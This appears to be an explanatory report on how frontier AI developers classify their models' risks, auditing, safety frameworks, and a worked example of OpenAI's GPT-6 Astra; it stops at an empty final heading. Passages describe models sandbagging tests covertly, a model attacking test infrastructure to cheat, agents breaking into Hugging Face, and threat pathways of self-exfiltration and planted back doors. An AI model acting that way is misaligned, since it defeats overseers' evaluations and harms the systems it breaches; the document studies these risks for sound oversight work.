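# Self-assessment and independent audit of AI developers' risk classifications

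## What is an AI risk classification, and how does a developer assign one?

An AI risk classification is a judgement that assigns an AI model or system to a category or level of danger, with duties or safeguards attached. Frontier developers, which train general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level, mostly classify their own products. On 1 September 2026, for example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the top level on the company's scale for cyberattack capability. Two days later it released the model with extra safeguards. OpenAI had written the scale, chosen the tests and made the decision.

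Laws in California and the European Union now refer to company policies of this kind, so it matters how a developer assigns a risk level and what an outsider would need to see to check it.

### Legal categories, capability tiers and risk verdicts

People in the field use "classification" for three things. One is a legal category. Under the EU AI Act, a system counts as "high-risk" mainly because of its purpose. Software that screens job applicants or scores people's creditworthiness is generally high-risk, even if the model inside it is weak. The provider of a high-risk system must document it, manage its risks and allow for human oversight.

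A capability tier, by contrast, is a developer's own label for what a model can do in a dangerous field, such as hacking or making biological weapons. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" are capability tiers.

Developers also give an overall verdict in a risk report, which is a written argument for the level of risk their models pose. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published a 186-page risk report in August 2026. Part of it deals with misaligned models, which pursue aims their makers did not intend. Anthropic lists eight pathways from misalignment to catastrophe, including a model copying itself out of the company's computers and a model planting back doors in code. It splits the expected harm into parts and expresses each part as a product of probabilities. It rates one of these probabilities as high, because it had already seen the kind of misalignment in question, and argues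 that most of the others are low or very low.

A model in the top tier of a capability scale can still be judged low-risk, because safeguards affect the risk verdict but not the capability tier. A model with limited capabilities can also be legally classified as high-risk.

These classifications come at different stages of risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes its sequence of stages from the international standard ISO 31000. Planning sets the scope and the criteria for acceptable risk. Identification finds the sources of risk and the events they might lead to. Analysis estimates how likely and how bad the consequences are, evaluation compares the estimate with the criteria, and mitigation reduces the risk until it is acceptable. An EU legal category depends largely on a system's intended purpose, so a provider can often settle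 it during planning, before any testing. A developer assigns a capability tier between analysis and evaluation. The verdict of a risk report comes after mitigation and concerns the remaining risk.

Risk managers use "evaluation" to mean the step of deciding whether a risk is acceptable, while AI developers use it to mean a test of what a model can do or tends to do. In the ISO sequence, such a test belongs under analysis.

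### Self-assessment, verification and audit

In a self-assessment, a developer classifies its own model. Verification checks one specific claim, such as whether a model got a stated score on a stated test. An audit is broader. An outside party systematically examines, using evidence the public cannot see, whether a developer's claims are true and whether it has met its standards. In practice, people use these terms much more loosely. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, complains that people use "audit", "evaluation", "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its faults) and "assurance" interchangeably, and that the words are losing their meaning as a result.

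Bogen sorts assessments by independence instead. The least independent assessors are a company's own staff, who have direct and privileged access to the systems and can be very thorough. Credible outsiders with no great stake in the result come next, and they verify particular properties or practices. The most independent assessors probe a company's claims with no constraint on what they ask or how they describe what they find. More independent assessors tend to have less access. An employee can look at nearly everything but works for the company that wants to release the product, while a fully independent researcher may have only the public version of the model.

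Much of the outside work on frontier models falls between self-assessment and independent audit. Before OpenAI released Astra, the security company Irregular tested its hacking ability and the nonprofit SecureBio tested its knowledge of biology. These outside evaluations were not really audits, because OpenAI decided what the results meant for the model's tier. In November 2026 OpenAI went further, announcing in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from a secure environment on its premises.

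### Where safety frameworks came from

Developers assign capability tiers under safety frameworks, which are published policies that state which severe risks a company tracks, what thresholds it sets, and what it will do when a model crosses one. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, first proposed such policies, calling them "responsible scaling policies", and OpenAI published the first version of its own framework in December 2023. The practice spread after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where leading developers committed to publishing frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had done so.

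The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and lawmakers then built on them. Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one. Lawmakers probably used the frameworks partly because they had little else to refer to. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most AI risk management standards predate general-purpose models and deal with narrow systems. A legislature that did not want to write capability thresholds into a statute could require a company to state its own and hold the company to them.

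OpenAI now keeps two documents as a result. It published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, but said the older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

### How OpenAI assigns a tier

OpenAI's procedure is a good one to follow in detail because OpenAI has published both its rules and a recent case in which it applied them. The rules are in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). They may change soon, as Constantin (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. But the Critical threshold that OpenAI applied to Astra in September matches version 2 almost word for word.

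The company starts by choosing which dangers to track. A field of capability has to meet five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can trace a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm in that field.
- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
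- Net new: nobody could bring it about at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm strikes at once, or no feasible remedy exists.

Three fields meet all the criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research itself. Nuclear and radiological weapons are on a secondary list of "Research Categories", partly because nobody can study them fully outside classified settings. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm. The second criterion also means that a danger no one yet knows how to test for cannot have a tier.

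Capability thresholds are the levels of ability that trigger safeguards. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. Each field has its own wording. In biology, High means the model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. Critical means it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle with no human involved. In self-improvement, High means the model has an effect like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

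OpenAI defines these thresholds in words, so for its automated tests it also sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have crossed one of the written thresholds. Staff collect the results in a Capabilities Report for an internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, which can accept that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive" such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. OpenAI bases the decision on "holistic judgment" rather than scores alone, and considers all the evidence, including how good the tests were.

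A test can also miss abilities that a model has. Testers try to bring out everything a model can do, which is called elicitation. Under the framework, they should use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks), and a version of the model that rarely refuses, so that their results match what a determined attacker could get. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, because better methods may turn up after release. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI tried this with Astra by telling it to do badly on certain tests and to hide the fact. The company concluded that if the model sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This weakens the assurance that a low score can give, although Astra was following instructions and the experiment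 is not evidence that it sandbagged the tests that decided its tier.

The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, and Leadership makes the decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's participation. A safety committee of the board of directors can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

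The tier determines which safeguards a model needs and when. A High model needs them before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if the company never intends to release it. Version 2 has a long list of example safeguards for High, from training the model to refuse dangerous requests to checking users' identities, but no equivalent list for Critical. OpenAI instead committed to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that tier.

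The last step is publication. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its results in each tracked field and its reasons for deploying the model, except for details it thinks it must redact for safety or to protect intellectual property. It publishes these in a system card, a long document released with a new model.

### A worked example: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI classified Astra in two steps. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of internal testing, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. None of its earlier models had gone above High. OpenAI immediately tightened security around Astra and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new controls. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level.

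A model meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find flaws that the software's makers do not know about and build working attacks through them, called zero-day exploits, without human intervention. The exploits must be "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is to devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

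OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI gave this result little weight because the model may have seen the flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead exploited a different one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did far better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

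The expert-led tests are the most directly relevant to the threshold. Staff gave Astra the source code of a hardened browser, standard tools and a goal, and were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours it had a working chain of exploits, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some of the protections in the public release. When asked to adapt the attack to the public release, it succeeded in another 12 hours. It also went from an ordinary user's privileges to control of a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours.

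Irregular's results were more mixed. On its suite of real software and hardware targets, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-day attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This is a reasonable reading, but the expert-led tests OpenAI describes cover only one browser and one kernel. Someone who read "many" and "all severity levels" strictly, and gave weight to Irregular's failures on fully hardened targets, could have argued for High. The card's text gives no numerical cut-off for the cyber tests that would settle the question, and OpenAI used its judgement to choose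 the more cautious tier.

It is less clear from the record whether OpenAI carried out the halt that version 2 prescribes for a Critical model. OpenAI had earlier paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents, during a hacking test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in that incident. OpenAI then went on with smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and on 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. The formal finding came four days later, after OpenAI had drawn up the new safeguards, so the halt clause, read literally, may never have applied.

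In biology, where OpenAI rated Astra High but not Critical, the procedure looks more mechanical. The card gives a cut-off for every test.

| Test | Tier it informs | Cut-off | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 31% | 55.8% (63.1% with refusals counted as correct) |
| Errors in published lab protocols | High | 54% | 41.4% (45.4%) |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | High | 80% | 63.3% (90.0%) |
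| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | High | 36.4% | 48.4% (63.5%) |
| Packaging of a viral vector | Critical | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Effect of mutations on a human protein | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Cell entry by bat coronaviruses | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a bacterial virus (lower is better) | Critical | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra passed three of the four cut-offs for High and none of those for Critical. One of the three passes depended on the allowance for elicitation. Astra refused so many of the tacit knowledge questions that its raw score fell below the cut-off, and it passed only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get a conservative upper bound.

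The cut-offs are less firmly grounded than their decimal places suggest. Those for High are mostly based on human experts' scores on the same questions, which provide a fixed reference point. For three of the four Critical tests, all of them new, OpenAI admits that setting a threshold was difficult and that it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a statistical baseline in one case. The cut-off for the viral vector test is also provisional, and Astra would have exceeded it if OpenAI had set it at 0.5. Passing one test would not have made the model Critical, but it would have made the conclusion much harder to defend. Under version 2, a Critical classification in biology triggers the same halt as one in cybersecurity.

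In September, Astra was below High in self-improvement. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, High when it launched the model on 17 November, eleven weeks after the first Astra's release, and left the accompanying GPT-6.2 Sol below that level. Both GPT-6.2 models are Critical in cybersecurity.

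### Capability as a proxy for risk

A capability tier describes what a model can do, whereas risk is defined by the probability and severity of harm to people, according to ISO/IEC Guide 51, the safety standard that Ziosi and colleagues follow. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) accordingly want tiers based on expected harm. In their illustration, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second might not be.

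Aviation has such a limit. Under the certification rules for large passenger aircraft in the United States and Europe, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, which regulators take to mean a chance of about one in a billion per flight-hour or less. At that rate, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would expect one such failure from a given cause every twenty years. Engineers can estimate this chance because they know how often parts fail and can check their estimates against decades of service records.

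A comparable figure for Astra would require estimates of how many people with access to the model will attempt a serious attack, how often they will get past the safeguards, how often the attack will then succeed where it would have failed without the model, and how much damage it will do. Multiplying these estimates for each kind of attack and adding up the results would give the expected harm. The tests in a system card mainly inform the third estimate, how often the model makes the difference between failure and success. OpenAI also has some evidence on how often attackers will get past the safeguards. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking. But that rate comes from a fixed set of tests, and a real attacker can keep trying.

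Capability tiers also don't measure what a model is inclined to do. OpenAI built a test in which a model working on a very hard hacking exercise could cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra was in the higher tier but behaved better, at least under those conditions, so the tiers alone would have misled anyone trying to judge which model was more likely to cause an accident.

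Caputo and colleagues give two practical reasons for classifying risk by capability: capability tests are fairly simple to run, and they avoid the large uncertainties of estimating likelihood and severity. They also list drawbacks. A model's abilities can be uneven, so a test may miss the dangerous ones. Test scores are only lower bounds on what a model can do, and they don't measure how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed. They think actual risk estimates are most feasible in cybersecurity, because the field has a mature tradition of risk management and a system for reporting incidents, and because small AI-enabled harms will probably show up before large ones. The risk of losing control over an AI system is much harder to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so widely. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls the structured safety arguments of other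 industries a "north star", but acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability adds complexity.

A proxy can still be useful if somebody has shown how it relates to what it stands for. Stelling and colleagues describe how a company could show this. It would first state the most risk it is willing to accept, as a probability and a severity. It would then pair each capability threshold with a required strength of safeguards, and show by modelling that a model which meets both stays within the stated limit. Developers have mostly not stated such a limit in measurable terms. OpenAI's framework quantifies severity, in deaths and in dollars, but its standard for likelihood is that safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

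## Do developers' classifications favour risks and capabilities already known?

Judging by what they have published, developers mostly favour risks and capabilities already known. OpenAI could put Astra in a tier for hacking because it had already listed hacking as a danger, written thresholds for it and built tests. A danger that nobody has listed has no threshold and no test, so it cannot raise a model's classification, however serious it is.

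Developers' classifications can favour known risks and capabilities without anyone acting in bad faith. Developers work from a short list of risk domains. They study what a model can do more closely than where and how people will use it. Their testers may miss capabilities that better tools would reveal. They judge likelihood partly from past incidents, which exclude harms that have not happened yet. Some also compare a new model with models already on the market, so each release raises the level of danger that the next model must exceed to count as riskier. Commercial motives may add to the bias, but these habits would exist without them.

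### A short list of dangers

The best evidence on the lists comes from a study of twelve companies' safety frameworks by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They turned an earlier proposal for how AI companies should manage risk, which borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, into 65 weighted criteria. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. The team scored each company on every criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (nothing left to improve). One researcher drafted the governance scores, another drafted the rest, and two more checked all of them for consistency. The team published its reasons for every score.

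The companies scored between 7% (Cohere, Microsoft and Naver) and 32% (OpenAI) on risk identification, with a median of 16%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 47%.

Nine of the twelve companies tracked between two and four domains. The usual ones were cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation (using a model to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale); and loss of control, including automated AI research. Only Google DeepMind covered all four. Most companies gave no reason for leaving a domain out, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% for explaining their exclusions.

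Cohere said it excluded nuclear and radiological risks and self-replicating AI because studies of how likely they were to cause real harm were "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". That may be a fair description of the research, but limited research on a danger doesn't show that the danger is small.

Companies scored lowest on finding risk domains that are not yet on anyone's list. Eight got 0% and the other four got 10%. Amazon and G42 suggested that red-teaming might turn up new risks, and Nvidia suggested that it might test for "emerging risks", but no company described a process for discovering them. OpenAI used to have one. Its first framework, in 2023, set up a workstream for adding new categories of risk and called the existing list "almost certainly not exhaustive". Meta came closest among the current frameworks. It holds threat-modelling workshops and is open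 to adding "entirely new risk domains", but it adds new risks to its assessments only once a model can complete a threat scenario from beginning to end. A model that made an unfamiliar kind of harm much easier without completing every step would not trigger the process.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, had scored five of the same developers in July 2025. It gave OpenAI 3% for identifying unknown risks and gave Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI 0%. This only weakly supports SaferAI's findings, since the two organisations used closely matching criteria. Scores also depend heavily on the scorer's judgement and on which version of a framework was scored. Meta got 33% for risk identification from the institute and 23% from SaferAI, while xAI got 5% and then 22%. But both organisations gave scores near zero for unknown risks. The institute gave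 that item only a fifth of the weight within risk identification, so a company could have ignored unknown risks and still scored 80%. The low totals for risk identification therefore also reflect thin coverage of known risks and too few detailed scenarios of how those risks would lead to harm.

### Have the 2026 revisions changed the lists?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all published new or revised documents in 2026. Their lists of dangers have grown, but the additions are dangers the field was already discussing.

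Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), revised in April, keeps the same four domains. Google had added harmful manipulation the previous September, and Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the company had built a new suite of tests for it, some with human participants. So developers can add domains to their lists and build tests for them. Google also writes that it considers a wide range of risks, using its own taxonomies and experts as well as outside research, and that it continues to look for further domains. This is closer to what SaferAI was asking for, but Google's description of the step doesn't specify a method, a timetable or who is responsible. Google DeepMind (2025) had already announced "systematic risk identification" with the previous version, and Stelling and colleagues gave that version no more than 10% for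 finding new domains.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers all four domains. These include manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier, though OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets out no tiers for it. Because the document exists to meet legal requirements, the longer list probably reflects lawmakers' choices more than the company's own search for risks.

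The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets thresholds in four areas. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. The research threshold covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, partly because that field is "more tractable to assess" than the others. Even when a developer broadens a definition, its classification still depends on the part it knows how to test.

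### Ability and the conditions of use

How dangerous a model is depends partly on its affordances, which are the things it has the means and permission to do, such as reaching the internet, running code, spending money or acting without asking anyone. Ziosi and colleagues find that many frontier developers concentrate on what models can do and tend to do, and give less systematic attention to affordances and the setting of use. A model that answers questions in a chat window can therefore get the same capability tier as a copy of it that runs unattended inside a bank's network.

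Developers have a practical reason for this emphasis. They can test a model's abilities in-house before release, but many harms appear only after other companies have built the model into products. Some harms hardly show up in performance scores. Whether a model unlawfully discriminates against job applicants, for example, depends a good deal on who uses it and for what decision.

The 2026 revisions have made a real difference here. Anthropic now heads its list "Capability or usage threshold", and its threshold for misaligned AI applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A model could cross it without further training if a company gave it a more trusted job. OpenAI seems to be moving in the same direction. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concluded that OpenAI needed a broader approach than the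 current Preparedness Framework, and promised a revision that would better reflect the environments in which models operate.

### What past incidents leave out

Risk management standards for AI advise companies to study reports of earlier failures in similar systems. Google follows this advice when it decides whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, weighing, among other things, how often related events have happened and how severe they were.

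However, the incident records are a poor sample. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may over-represent the events that attracted the most public attention, which are not necessarily the most likely or most severe. The databases also cannot include incidents that have not happened yet.

A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose a company has deployed a model in 1,000 sensitive settings without a serious accident. If the settings are independent and equally risky, the true accident rate could still be as high as 0.3% per setting, because at that rate there would be no accidents in 1,000 settings about 5% of the time. The next 1,000 deployments would then produce three accidents on average. This bound also assumes that future deployments carry the same risk as past ones, which is doubtful for a new model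 with new abilities.

Counting past incidents is still sensible for frequent, modest harms such as everyday fraud, where there are many cases and conditions change slowly. It is of little use for the rare disasters that safety frameworks mainly cover.

### When testers miss part of a model's ability

Even inside a listed domain, a developer can classify a model too low if its tests don't bring out everything the model can do. Testers may have allowed the model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reports that in October 2024 it found some of its own tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step and taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models, and began to track such gaps.

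Other companies have promised less. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found provisions on elicitation in seven of twelve policies. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for matching its elicitation to what a realistic attacker could manage, but gave five companies 0%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for considering how fine-tuning or better scaffolding could make a model more capable after the test. Microsoft does commit to retesting at least every six months for this reason.

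An invented example shows how much a moderate shortfall can matter. Suppose a tier applies to any model that can succeed on at least 50% of a certain kind of task, and the developer checks this with 40 tasks. With full elicitation, a particular model would succeed 56% of the time, so it belongs in the tier. The testers' tools and prompts bring out only 46%. If every task has the same chance of success and the results are independent, the number of successes X follows a binomial distribution. The chance that the model gets at least 20 of the 40 tasks right is then

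P(X ≥ 20) = Σ C(40, k) × 0.46^k × 0.54^(40−k), summed from k = 20 to k = 40, which comes to 0.362.

The model reaches the threshold in about 36% of test runs, and the developer puts it in too low a tier in nearly two runs out of three.

Using 400 tasks instead of 40 would make this worse. The model would reach 50% in only about 6% of runs, because the extra tasks would reduce random error in the score but the test would still measure the wrong quantity.

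A lower trigger does help. If the developer treats 40% as a warning, the model needs only 16 successes to reach it, and the chance of that is 82.1%. This is almost the same as the chance with full elicitation and the original trigger (82.2%), because the trigger is four tasks lower and the shortfall in elicitation reduces the model's successes by four on average.

The price is more false alarms. How many more depends on how much ability the testers miss in models that really are below the threshold. Take a weaker model that would succeed on 40% of tasks with full elicitation:

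| Model | Success rate in the test | Runs with at least 20 of 40 | Runs with at least 16 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belongs in the tier (56%), testers miss ten points | 46% | 36.2% | 82.1% |
| Belongs in the tier (56%), full elicitation | 56% | 82.2% | 98.6% |
| Below the tier (40%), testers miss ten points | 30% | 0.6% | 11.5% |
| Below the tier (40%), full elicitation | 40% | 13.0% | 56.0% |

If the testers always miss ten points, the lower trigger works well. The developer catches the dangerous model more than twice as often, while false alarms for the weaker model rise from under 1% to about 12%. But if the testers already measure the weaker model's full ability, the lower trigger causes a false alarm in more than half of all runs. The developer can't easily tell which case it is in. If it knew how much ability its tests were missing, it could add that amount to the score instead of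 lowering the trigger.

Real tests also break the assumptions. When the tasks in a fixed set differ in difficulty, scores vary less from run to run, which lowers the 36% and raises the 82%. When success on different tasks rises and falls together, scores vary more, and both figures move toward 50%. Such correlation is quite likely, because small changes in prompting can shift a model's results across a whole test.

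False alarms do less harm if the trigger only starts a further review, which is how the leading developers use it. Reaching one of OpenAI's indicative thresholds leads to a review by its Safety Advisory Group. Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model passes one, Google examines how close the model is to the critical level. If it judges that the model is far from that level and the risk is acceptable, it may change the alert threshold. This is reasonable after a false alarm, but the margin of safety then depends on Google correctly judging that the alarm was false.

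The shortfall will probably differ between domains. Google notes that outsiders who want to misuse a model may work much harder to bring out its abilities than Google does when it assesses the risk. Google does not expect anyone to work much harder than it does at using models for AI research, so in that domain it can also look at how much its own research has sped up.

### Comparisons with a moving baseline

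Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, which is how much risk it adds compared with some baseline. The result can depend on which baseline they choose. If a new model helps a novice make a known biological weapon exactly as much as a rival's model already on sale, it adds no risk compared with the rival's model, but it may add a great deal compared with the tools of 2021.

OpenAI uses 2021 as its baseline for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's example of a baseline, in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These baselines stay fixed as models improve. Google considers the current market, at least when it judges whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable. It reasons that the extra risk from its own release is probably low if other publicly available models are similarly capable and have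 few safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found the same kind of reasoning in Meta's framework, where a model reaches the threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario.

Google's reasoning is sound for a single decision, because withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. European transport regulators use a similar principle, under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the best existing one. But their principle caps total risk, while a limit on marginal risk allows a small increase with each release. If each release may raise the overall risk by up to 10% over what is already available, then after ten releases the risk can be 2.6 times its starting level without anyone breaking the rule. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a "boiling frog" dynamic. They add that developers' baselines differ so much, from human performance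 to a company's own previous model, that outsiders cannot easily compare the results or add them up.

A moving baseline therefore favours existing capabilities, because an ability no longer counts as a danger once it is common, even if nobody ever decided that it was acceptable. A developer can remedy this fairly simply by reporting both the increase since a fixed year and the increase over current rivals.

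### How far do the replies answer the charge?

A developer with limited staff should work on engineered pandemics and attacks on power grids before it works on dangers that no one can yet describe. This is a good argument for short lists. It doesn't explain why so few companies give reasons for their exclusions, which would take a page or two, or why only Meta, among the twelve, had committed to even a modest ongoing search for new domains. It also doesn't justify under-elicitation or moving baselines, which lower the classification of the risks that should come first.

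Another reply is that speculative risks are hard to test, so including them would fill a framework with thresholds nobody could apply. A tier without a test does invite arbitrary decisions, and a made-up test might be worse than none. But a company can track a danger without giving it tiers. OpenAI now handles manipulation this way, and thinks monitoring after release may suit it better than testing beforehand. Google's tests for manipulation also suggest that a company can find ways to measure a risk once it takes the risk seriously. Requiring a danger to be measurable before it is listed, as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does, gives a company less reason to fund the research that would make it measurable.

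The most convincing reply is that some developers apply safeguards before they are sure a model needs them. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. OpenAI says it required extra monitoring for all of Astra's work with tools while a Critical classification was still only a possibility. Google has added "tracked capability levels" below its critical ones to catch significant risks that appear at lower levels of ability. Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated AI research, but found this "increasingly difficult" to establish with confidence. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

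This largely answers the complaint about under-elicitation, provided that the tests reveal enough of a model's ability to leave the developer unsure whether it has reached the threshold. If testers miss most of that ability, the developer will wrongly conclude that the model is below the threshold. Early safeguards also do nothing about unlisted dangers, because a developer applies them only when it has considered a danger and cannot rule it out.

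SaferAI scored the companies' documents and not their practice, a limitation that Stelling and colleagues accept. Anthropic, for instance, described open-ended red-teaming in research it published in 2022, but the study gives no credit for such work unless it appears in the current framework. The scores for Anthropic also refer to its policy of May 2025, which it has since rewritten. The study therefore shows that most developers had not promised to look for new risks, which matters if regulators want to hold them to their frameworks, but it can't show that they never look. Practice can also be worse than the documents, since a company may not do what it has written, and the study checked whether a framework contains a process without judging whether the process is any good. Finding out whether a developer searches for new risks would require access to its internal records.

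### Looking for dangers nobody has listed

Engineers in other industries have had to find unfamiliar hazards for decades, and several of their methods start from the system instead of a list of harms. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team writes down how a system is supposed to work and then applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part. A team could apply this method to an AI agent that fixes software, runs in a sealed environment and needs approval for every change. For "more", the team might ask what happens if the agent has more access than intended, perhaps through a shared service that someone forgot. For "no", it might consider a change that no human reviews because the reviewer is another AI agent. "Less" could mean logs with less detail than an investigator would need. For each deviation, the team looks for causes and consequences and notes existing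 safeguards.

In the structured what-if technique, a facilitator prompts a group with "what if" questions. Failure mode and effects analysis examines how each component of a system could fail. Fishbone analysis starts from a bad outcome and works backward to its possible causes.

Engineers developed most of these methods for systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour, and Ziosi and colleagues expect them to work less well for frontier AI. A general-purpose model has no single intended use to deviate from, and its parts interact in ways that a component-by-component analysis will miss. One proposed adaptation, by Wisakanto and colleagues and summarised by Ziosi and colleagues, starts from a taxonomy of a system's aspects, such as its capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances, and traces how each could lead to harm. Koessler and Schuett recommend fishbone analysis where uncertainty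 is high, but warn that it is poorly suited to risks such as competition between developers, where causes and effects feed back into each other. They also recommend risk taxonomies to reduce blind spots, though they caution that a long taxonomy can look complete when it isn't.

In open-ended testing, testers explore what a model does without a checklist of harms and follow up whatever surprises them. Judging by the Future of Life Institute's criteria, this requires enough time, resources and access to the model, people with the expertise to recognise a hazard, an outside team as well as an internal one, and a commitment not to interfere with the outside team's findings. This method can reveal behaviour that nobody would have thought to list. But it finds only what a model does during testing, so it is weaker at detecting harms that take months to develop or depend on millions of users.

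Outside experts can help identify risks that developers overlook. A fraud investigator or a hospital pharmacist may see a route to harm that an AI researcher would miss, because they know how things already go wrong in their own field. Companies can bring them in through interviews, workshops or scenario exercises, in which participants work through possible futures and their consequences. The British government has run such exercises for AI, with imagined outcomes ranging from gradual adoption to global catastrophe. These exercises help people consider more dangers, but they don't show which are likely.

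There is little evidence on how well methods for identifying risks work for AI. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals, adaptations and cautions, but no figures for what share of real hazards a method finds. Nobody can measure that share directly, because nobody has a complete list of hazards to compare against. Researchers could instead apply the methods to an older model, using only what people knew at the time, and count how many of its later incidents the methods would have predicted.

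A developer could also estimate how many hazards it has missed with a technique that ecologists use to count animals and software engineers use to estimate undiscovered bugs. Two teams search separately. Suppose the first finds 30 hazards, the second finds 24, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it has also found 40% of all hazards, the total is about 60. Together the teams have found 42, so about 18 remain.

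The estimate depends on the teams being independent. If both had worked from the same taxonomy, they might have had 20 hazards in common instead of 12. The same arithmetic would then give an estimated total of 36, of which they would have found 34, and the search would look almost complete. A developer that wants to know what its list leaves out would do better with a second team that has never seen that list.

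## Do commercial incentives push classifications down?

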